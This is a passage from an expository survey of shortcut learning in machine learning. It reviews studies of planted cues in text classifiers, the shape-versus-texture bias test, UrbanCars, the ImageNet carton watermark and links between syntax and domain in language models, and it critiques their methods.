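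As with the red circle, training on three of the four combinations still leaves the rule ambiguous, because "X if the passage contains code or is in Spanish" also fits them. A classifier can therefore label Spanish prose X and still fit all the training data.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to label sentences as positive or negative. Singh varied the share of training examples that contained an added cue, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other examples had no added cue.

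On test sentences without the cue, Llama's accuracy fell from 93.2% when no training examples contained the cue to 49.0% when 99% did, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Most of Llama's drop came as the share of training examples with the cue rose from 95% to 99%, which widened the gap between its accuracy on sentences with and without the cue from 17.8 to 51 percentage points.

The capitals never contradicted a label, so a model had good reason to use them when they were present. With 99% of the training examples marked, a model that followed only the capitals and guessed on the rest would get 99.5% right. Using the capitals where available and the meaning otherwise would be more accurate, but only on the 20 unmarked examples in a training set of 2,000. An ordinary test sentence is mostly in lower case, like the positive training examples, so a model that relied on letter case would tend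 to call all such sentences positive and be right about half the time, as Llama was.

Singh also ran larger experiments with 10,000 training examples. The share of marked examples was still 99%, which left 100 unmarked. Llama reached 69.6% on sentences without the cue. This fits the finding that the number of exceptions matters more than their share. However, the larger set also meant more training, and Gemma improved by only one point.

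Two other cues did less harm. One was a prefix, "Speaker 1" for positive sentences and "Speaker 2" for negative ones. The other was word overlap, which already existed in the data. Models tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. Singh trained probes for the label and for the cue and measured how closely the two probes' directions aligned. The directions stayed further apart for the prefix than for capitals. Singh concludes that a cue does the most harm when the model represents it in much the same way as the label. Singh also tested a training penalty that pushes the two representations apart.

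| Cue in 99% of training examples | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty | Extra weight on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

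The last column shows results for a standard method that finds the training examples a first model gets wrong, then trains again with more weight on them. With capitals, Llama made only seven errors in 10,000 examples, so the method had almost no examples to give more weight.

The penalty's results need independent replication. It improves results by exactly 10.0 points in four comparisons and worsens them by exactly 0.2 in the other two, which is unusually regular for separately trained models. The numerical results come from one random seed, and the plots for the other seeds are labelled "illustrative".

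In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) studied models that write full answers. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. In some, correct answers to questions about a document always included an irrelevant date. In others, correct solutions to arithmetic problems always contained a word such as "number". They used three training methods and produced 162 models in total.

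Raising the share from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy, though in arithmetic it mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly. Among the document tasks, accuracy dropped most when the preferred response was always "no answer". Methods that learn from both good and bad answers did better at arithmetic, while training on good answers alone did better on most document questions.

Some cues may have done so little harm because a model that writes its answer can follow the cue and still use the intended skill. For example, it can include the word "number" and still do the sum correctly. By contrast, a classifier that has to choose between X and Y must follow one feature when the two disagree. A model that always replies "no answer" can't do both either, because that reply replaces the answer it would otherwise give.

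## Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture

The best-known test of which cue a network follows uses pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed such pictures to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. People mostly answered with the shape, "cat", while the networks mostly answered with the texture, "elephant". The result surprised many researchers, who had assumed that these networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The result has since drawn objections that apply to any test in which two cues conflict.

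### How the test works

The pictures come from 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture is usually a close-up of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it is often many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers kept only photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

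They then combined objects with textures by style transfer, which redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. They made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of categories, for a total of 1,280. The analysis excludes 80 of these because their shape and texture come from the same category.

Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. To compare the networks with them, the researchers grouped ImageNet's classes into the same 16 categories. The score, called shape bias, is

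shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue do not count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The best-known conclusion is that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people tend to classify them by shape. The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. This network's shape bias was 81%, so its design does not prevent it from relying on shape.

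### Ambiguous pictures, ordinary labels

The ambiguity here is in the test pictures, whereas in the card-sorting test and the text contests it was in the training labels. The networks learned from ordinary photographs with ordinary labels, but a cat with elephant skin has no single correct label. As Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, both "cat" and "elephant" are right if we consider only the information in the picture.

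It is therefore harder to tell whether a network that follows texture has ignored evidence than it is with a diagonal dataset. ImageNet does not have separate labels for the class that each photograph's shape indicates and the class that its texture indicates, so we cannot simply count the photographs on which the two disagree.

Geirhos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from tests of BagNets, networks that classify a picture only by adding up evidence from small patches. A BagNet had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs with patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and for 86.4% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%. Tiny patches are therefore enough for most photographs, but a network that used only them would be less accurate. This does not prove that the ordinary network gains from shape, because larger patches also show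 more texture.

### Can anyone see both cues?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to three parts of the design:

- The textures contain more than texture. They keep colours and pieces of outline, so a network that answers "chair" to a boat covered in chairs may have recognised the shape of a chair.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence across the whole picture therefore receives more evidence for the texture.
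- The icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have led people to look for matching shapes.

There is good evidence that the background affects shape bias. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, 2025) removed the texture outside the object and tested 86 networks. Shape bias rose substantially, and for ordinary networks the increase was about as large as the one from training on stylized pictures. A blank background may also make the outline easier to see, so the increase may not come only from having less texture. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker there too.

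The objection about icons is harder to assess. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and answer by texture, and the participants still showed a substantial shape bias. But the silhouettes could have influenced those answers too.

A more basic problem is that one of the cues may be unrecognisable. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in a sample of the pictures. The participants named the right shape 78% of the time and the right texture only 42%. In one picture, elephant skin hides the keyboard. The earlier check that networks could classify every source picture missed such cases because it took place before style transfer combined the pictures.

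These figures let us estimate how much of people's shape bias comes from textures they could not recognise. Suppose a person recognises the shape with probability s and the texture with probability t, independently, and picks one at random after recognising both. The expected shape bias is then

[s(1 − t) + st/2] / (s + t − st)

With s = 0.78 and t = 0.42, this is 71%. A person with no preference would therefore appear to prefer shape, but less strongly than the 96% that Geirhos and colleagues measured. The estimate is rough because it combines two experiments with different people and procedures. It suggests that recognisability explains part of the human result and a preference for shape, perhaps strengthened by the icons, explains the rest.

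### New pictures with one cue each

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. Each category has 300 pictures, for a total of 6,000.

To make a shape picture, a program cuts the object out of a photograph, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. The researchers then removed pictures with unclear cues, although they got similar results without this step.

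The study compared how well people recognised the cues in the two sets of pictures. The agreement score is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree.

| | Original shapes | Original textures | New shapes | New textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Agreement between people | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Average accuracy of CNNs | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

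The last row does not compare like with like. A network gives one answer to each original picture, so answering with the texture counts as an error on shape even if the network could have recognised the shape. However, the two original figures add up to only 25%, so about three-quarters of the networks' answers matched neither cue.

Those figures allow any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as an answer. The original test considers only 16 categories, and Kim and colleagues argue that this distorts the results. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" is not one of the 16, the test records "cat" and the network seems to have recognised a cat.

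With the shorter list, the networks' average accuracy rises to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. These averages imply a shape bias of 40%, which does not fit the paper's results for individual networks, nearly all of which are below 30%. The short list makes recognition look better than it is, but it barely changes ResNet-50's shape bias, which is 19% with the full list and 22% with the short one.

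### What a ratio hides

Shape bias does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues compare two networks. The first gives the shape answer for 8% of pictures and the texture answer for 2%, while the second gives them for 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the first network's answer matches neither cue for 90% of pictures.

REFINED-BIAS therefore scores each cue separately. For N pictures of a cue, where rᵢ is the position of the correct category in the network's ranking for picture i,

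sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

Each picture's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct category, and the network's sensitivity is the average of these scores. If a network ranks the correct categories for three pictures first, second and tenth, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53.

The table shows Kim and colleagues' results for five networks and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small pixel changes designed to mislead it.

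| Network | Shape bias, original pictures | Shape sensitivity, new pictures | Texture sensitivity, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 × 9 patches | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AlexNet | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| InceptionV3 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The BagNet result supports the new images as a test of shape recognition, because a network that uses only tiny patches should be unable to recognise shapes. AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16 but is worse at recognising shapes.

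Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 74% while its shape sensitivity fell. Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure of the original test, but the training may have made the network follow shape when shape and texture conflict, even though it still recognises textures alone. REFINED-BIAS cannot test this possibility because its pictures never contain two conflicting cues. The comparison does show that a network's shape bias can rise without the network getting better at recognising shapes.

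Doshi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different test. They generated pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 square patches in two ways, for example as a wolf and as an elephant. A pair counts as correct only if the network classifies both pictures correctly. Recognising the patches is not enough, because both pictures contain the same ones. With nine categories, a network guessing at random would get 1/81 of the pairs right, about 1.2%.

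Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score. A transformer with 76% ImageNet accuracy scored 24% on the pairs, while another with 75% accuracy, trained on images with accompanying text, scored 78%.

### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues distinguish a network's preference, which is the cue it follows when two disagree, from its reliance, which is the cue it depends on more in ordinary pictures. The two can differ, as in a hypothetical classifier that adds up points. It gives "elephant" 5 points for elephant skin, "cat" and "dog" 3 points each for fur, and "cat" 2 points for the shape of a cat.

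| Picture | Elephant | Cat | Dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0 | 5 | 3 | Cat |
| Cat with elephant skin | 5 | 2 | 0 | Elephant |
| Cat without texture | 0 | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without shape | 0 | 3 | 3 | Cat or dog |

This classifier prefers texture in the conflict, yet it needs shape to recognise an ordinary cat and can do without texture.

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on shape, texture and colour by removing one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outlines of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

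The twenty participants chose between written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much accuracy people and networks kept, relative to their original accuracy. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, but the second was trained for longer, on pictures altered in more varied ways. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
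|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but only 28% on images with disrupted local shape. People kept 76% on the latter. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The pattern held for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But networks for satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture, and several medical networks relied heavily on colour.

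The first part of the conclusion depends on whether the alterations did equal damage. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical filter left about half the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The measures have different scales, so they do not settle the question, but they give a reason to doubt that the comparison is fair. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares. The modern training included alterations that may resemble shuffling, so the improvement from 28% to 62% may partly reflect familiarity with such pictures.

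Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare alterations that do equal damage. They described each picture by a fixed set of simple image measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an alteration is

1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

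If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks the researchers tested lost more accuracy from blurring the pictures than from warping them. This suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, replacing the edge-preserving filter with a plain blur and shuffling with warping. In their pilot test, before they matched the damage, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, so matching is not the only reason for the different result. Blurring also weakens outlines, so some of the loss may come from damage to shape. The researchers accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks and measurements they used.

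Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues' method for not fully accounting for fine texture and for still using ratios. The objection to ratios is weak here, because Burgert and colleagues also report accuracy on the original photographs, which was 95% for the standard ResNet-50 and 97% for people.

Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on three networks whose training should have encouraged the use of shape. REFINED-BIAS showed the expected shift towards shape, but the measure from Burgert and colleagues did not. Three networks are a small sample, and the test assumes that the training worked as intended. Results on the picture pairs from Doshi and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption for stylized training, which barely improved the recognition of whole shapes.

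REFINED-BIAS takes its shape and texture scores from different categories, so a difference between the scores may reflect how easy particular categories, such as hourglasses and strawberries, are to recognise. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, the shift towards shape was no longer statistically significant for any of the four kinds of training expected to produce it. The results may therefore not apply to categories such as boats, which have a clear outline but no characteristic surface.

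### What remains of the original result

It is still true that many ImageNet-trained networks follow texture when it conflicts with shape. Geirhos and colleagues found this in networks of several designs, in one trained on a different photo collection and, more weakly, without style transfer. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on how much of the picture the texture covers and whether both cues are recognisable. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which still uses the original pictures, reports that results vary greatly between object categories, so an average can also be misleading.

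Networks that favour texture on this test may still be able to recognise shapes. ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22% but is about equally sensitive to shape and texture when they are presented separately. The test also does not show which cue a network needs for ordinary photographs, and the two experiments that measured this directly disagree.

A model's preference for shape or texture can also depend on the prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the original pictures to vision-language models, which had a shape bias of between 53% and 74% when choosing from a list of categories. Different prompts moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% without much change in how often its answers matched either the shape or the texture. Specifying shape or texture in the question makes a picture with two defensible labels less ambiguous, but an ordinary classifier cannot take that instruction.

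### Checks for designers

Designers can avoid most of these problems by testing the finished pictures before using them to compare models. They should first ask people to identify the shape and the texture separately, to check that each cue is recognisable. To check a network that gives only one answer, they need versions of the pictures that contain a single cue. In the robot benchmark, the models could not detect knees in the small pictures, so ignoring knees would not show that a model prefers other features.

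The shape and texture cues should also be equally informative. The formula for expected shape bias gives the score that someone without a preference for either cue would get, which is ideally 50%. This score is 71% with the recognition rates for the original pictures and would be 56% with those for the new shapes and textures.

If the designers of the card-sorting test had made colour fainter until the networks used colour and shape equally, they would have removed the effect they wanted to measure. It is safer to balance the cues for people, or for separate networks trained on one cue at a time, and then leave the cues unchanged when testing the models.

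Designers should report a model's absolute sensitivity to each cue alongside any ratio between them. For pictures with conflicting cues, this means giving the shares of answers that match the shape, the texture and neither. Gavrikov and colleagues report the combined share of shape and texture answers because a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every picture it would otherwise classify by texture.

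## Constructed shortcuts that were also looked for in real data

A test with constructed pictures does not show whether the same failure happens in data that nobody arranged, even if people can recognise both cues in the pictures. Two groups of researchers built a test and then looked for the failure in real data, one using pictures and the other using text.

### Cars with two spurious cues

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset because Waterbirds and similar benchmarks contain only one spurious cue. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background and the object can each be urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or rural (a forest road, a cow).

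Each cue matches the car in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, independently of the other. So both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25% (20 pictures). In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

This training set is less ambiguous than a diagonal one, because a model that used only the two cues and guessed when they disagreed would get 5% of the training pictures wrong.

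The researchers first average a model's test accuracy across the combinations, weighting each by how common it was in training. They then measure how far accuracy falls below this average when the background is misleading, when the object is, and when both are. The usual score, accuracy on the worst group, would not show which cue caused the drop. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, with the last three columns in percentage points.

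| Training method | Weighted accuracy | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| JTT, one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
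| JTT, two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When both cues were misleading, the ordinary network was right 28% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When Group DRO had labels for only one cue, it reduced the gap for that cue but more than doubled the gap for the other. Li and colleagues named this after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

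JTT trains without cue labels by giving extra weight to the examples that a briefly trained first model got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first model's answers matched the background in 83% of validation pictures and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Which examples get extra weight therefore depends on when the first model stops training.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains separate final layers on the original pictures, on pictures with swapped backgrounds and on pictures with swapped objects. Another classifier sets the weight of each layer. The method reduced all three gaps, but it requires knowing which cues to swap.

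### Does the model rely more on the other cue?

Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as greater reliance on a cue. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) shows that a gap can also widen when reliance on the cue stays the same.

In Alavi's simplest model, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts points for the right answer, and the answer is right if the total is positive. Evidence that is right with probability p is worth ln(p / (1 − p)) points. Suppose the visible body type indicates the right class 90% of the time and each cue does so 95% of the time. The body type is then worth 2.2 points and each cue is worth 2.9. The table assumes that the body type is clear.

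| Misleading cues | Model uses both cues | Model ignores background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Background | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Object | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both | −3.6 | −0.7 |

The object is worth 2.9 points in both columns. When the object misleads, a model that ignores the background gets the answer wrong because it is working without the background cue. The lowest total still rises, from −3.6 to −0.7. Alavi proves that, in this kind of model, removing another cue never lowers accuracy on the worst group.

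Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two spurious cues, a background and a watermark. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

Some of the UrbanCars results also fit this explanation. One method discards training pictures until the object no longer predicts the label. Its accuracy fell by 60.2 points when only the background was misleading and by 62.4 when both cues were, as expected if the object no longer affected its predictions. But the method keeps only about 800 of the 8,000 pictures, which could also make the car harder to learn and increase reliance on the background. The accuracy drops alone do not show how much each effect contributed.

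Alavi also repeated the UrbanCars experiment with newer methods. JTT again closed the background gap and widened the object gap, to 16.4 points. Training on pictures with exact replacements for both cues closed all three gaps and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. When an AI image editor made the replacements, worst-group accuracy reached only 72.0%. Across the benchmarks, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic checks changed the background.

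UrbanCars pictures are assembled from separate parts, so exact replacements are possible. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use this to compare a network's internal states with and without a cue. They find that the cue's influence spreads beyond its original location in the later layers, so correcting the states at that location eventually stops working.

### A watermark that nobody planted

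Li and colleagues then looked at ImageNet. Many training photographs in its "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the 50 carton photographs in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 48% of those 50 photographs, compared with 76% of all validation photographs.

The ImageNet-W test adds a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation photograph. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The two sets of photographs differ only in the watermark, so these changes are strong evidence that the network had learned to associate watermarks with cartons, even though nobody had altered its training data to create the association.

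Averaged over the models in the main comparison, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. Three versions of CLIP, which were not trained on ImageNet's labels, lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points overall and gained between 12 and 16 on cartons. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP.

The carton shortcut accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The watermark may also hide part of the object or favour other classes. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random Chinese characters to photographs and tested 20 ImageNet-trained networks on them. The scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also rose sharply. Latin letters and Hindi characters had weaker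 effects, mainly on classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site". However, a higher score for a class does not always change the network's answer.

The size of the effect also depends on the watermark's text. The watermark in ImageNet-W repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", which the researchers chose partly because it had a larger effect and partly because it looked more like the original watermarks. When they used the Chinese numbers from one to six instead, ResNet-50 lost only 6.1 points overall and gained 22 on cartons. With the English word "shortcut", it lost 6.4 and gained 8. The association is therefore well established, but 26.7 points is not a typical loss for watermarked photographs.

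ImageNet provides less evidence that fixing one shortcut worsens another. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, training on stylized pictures or on pictures with new backgrounds increased the carton gain from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three out of 50 carton photographs. Training the whole network on stylized pictures increased the gain from 40 to 52 points, or six photographs. This may be because style transfer often leaves the watermark visible or makes it clearer, but these changes are much smaller than the ones in UrbanCars.

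*SLANT* (2024), which presents a partly automated search for logos that mislead vision-language models, notes that people found the carton watermark by hand. Other such cues may remain unnoticed. *SwordBench* (2026) also uses ImageNet-W, but adds a watermark for each of ten classes during training to make models more sensitive to the watermarks. Its results therefore concern a shortcut that the researchers strengthened, whereas Li and colleagues tested existing networks without altering them.

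### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models associate a sentence's grammar with its subject matter, or domain. They describe grammar by a syntactic template, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. In their example, "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same template, and a model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the template instead of the meaning.

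The researchers took pairs of related names and terms from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. They used a separate template for each type of relation, such as country or genre, and kept the wording neutral so that words like "located" would not reveal the domain. They fine-tuned both base and instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 examples.

The test changes the wording in four ways. It also uses templates from other domains, such as the genre template for Paris and France. The table shows accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter instruction model, with the country template as the example.

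| Version | Example, after "Paris" | Own domain's template | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
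| Paraphrase | (the same meaning with a different sentence structure) | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Across all six models, accuracy with the exact wording fell by an average of 0.51 when the template came from another domain. Accuracy dropped in the larger models too. Fine-tuning can make a model's answer depend on which template it is given.

It is less clear that the changed answers are mistakes. The neutral prompts don't specify whether the answer should be a country, a genre or something else, and in training only the template indicated this. With the template for "instance of", one model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain". The test counts this as an error, but the model had learned to complete this template with the kind of thing the subject is. As with the red circle, the training data did not establish that the original answer should take priority.

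### Separating syntax from other causes

Shaib and colleagues use the pattern of scores to tell the shortcut from other explanations:

| Explanation | Own domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the task | High, except when the prompt's meaning is broken | The same |
| It has memorised the pairs | High for every version | High for every version |
| It has memorised the prompts | High for exact wording only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
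| It associates words with the domain | High for exact wording and synonyms, low for antonyms and nonsense | Low |
| It associates syntax with the domain | High even for antonyms and nonsense | Much lower |

The synthetic test results only partly fit the last row. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 with antonyms but 0.13 with nonsense that had the same template. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, the model should have scored well with the nonsense too. The antonym prompt is also a weak test of meaning, because lacking a detachment from something means almost the same as being connected to it. The exact, synonym and antonym versions share small words, such as "is", "to" and "a", most of which the nonsense version replaces. The model may have recognised the pattern of these words, which would be a narrower shortcut than one based on syntax alone.

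### Looking for the effect in FlanV2

The researchers then tested existing models on parts of FlanV2, a collection of instructions made by inserting examples into fixed templates. In one part, Sentiment140, the task is to identify the sentiment of short messages. In another, E-SNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Outsiders may not know which examples and templates a model saw together in training. The researchers therefore treated a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. They then tested the altered versions. The table shows accuracy with synonyms.

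| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain | Sentiment140, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The researchers attribute Llama's nearly unchanged E-SNLI scores to memorised examples. They confirmed training on these data only for OLMo-2-7B, and they call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative. They did not test reasoning models. The samples may also be very small, since Llama's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth.

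A more serious problem is that templates count as in-domain only if the model succeeds on them. A model that has learned no link between syntax and domain may still find some wordings harder than others. If synonyms change whether it is right in 20% of cases, it will score 0.80 on the templates it had answered correctly and 0.20 on the ones it had got wrong. The test would show a large drop even though the model had not learned the shortcut. Researchers could avoid this by using FlanV2's records to assign templates to domains before testing the model.

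OLMo's other Sentiment140 scores are not clear evidence of reliance on syntax either. In-domain, it scored 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with nonsense, which is closer to the pattern expected if it relied on words associated with the domain. GPT-4o scored higher in-domain on E-SNLI with antonyms and nonsense (both 0.89) than with synonyms (0.44). This looks more like reliance on syntax, but a prompt that lists the possible answers can reveal the task even when the instruction makes no sense. The evaluation shows that these models can be sensitive to wording, but not that associations between syntax and domain cause the errors.

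### Three claims that need different evidence

Researchers can show that training can induce a shortcut by choosing the data, adding a cue and testing what the model learned. To show that the shortcut also occurs outside constructed datasets, they need a model trained on data that nobody altered for the purpose, and a comparison that changes only the cue. To show how large the problem is, they also need to know how often the cue misleads the model in use.

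| Failure | Can training induce it? | Does it exist in models trained on ordinary data? | How large is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the background | Yes, in UrbanCars | Yes, in ImageNet models | ResNet-50 loses 5.2 points when backgrounds come from random classes |
| Taking a watermark as a sign of a carton | The original evidence comes from ordinary training | Yes, in many ImageNet models and in CLIP | Depends on the watermark, with unknown frequency in use |
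| One fix widening another gap | Yes, strongly in UrbanCars | Some evidence from ImageNet | A few carton photographs |
| Linking sentence patterns to domains | Yes, though small words may explain part of it | Suggestive evidence from OLMo-2-7B | Not established |

Showing that a network follows a planted cue does not show that networks follow the same cue in real data, because the designers choose how well the planted cue predicts the label. A network that follows the background when it predicts the label 95% of the time might not do so when it predicts the label 60% of the time. A shortcut can also be found in real data without being planted first, as Li and colleagues did with the carton shortcut.

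Checking real data supports the second claim only if the check looks for the same failure. The skin and bird photographs used with the robot benchmark did not test unlisted variants. Models usually receive the dashcam pictures in rsbench without their concept labels, and the conflict between shape and texture in the stylized images is artificial.

For the third claim, a rough estimate of the accuracy lost in use is q × d, where q is the share of inputs with the misleading cue and d is the drop in accuracy on those inputs. If 1% of photographs had a watermark that lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on them by 26.7 points, its overall accuracy would fall by about 0.27 points. For a company that sorts product photographs from Chinese shopping sites, where such watermarks are common, q could be much higher. ImageNet-W adds the watermark to every picture, so it measures d for one watermark but not q.

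Errors in real data can also have causes other than shortcuts. Bell and colleagues examined Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different parts of the world. Vision models do worse on pictures from non-Western regions, possibly because they rely on regional cues. To test this, the researchers compared an ordinary model with one that gave more weight to rare combinations of region and object. If a spurious cue caused most of the difficulty, the second model should have predicted the worst group's labels much better, but the difference was small.
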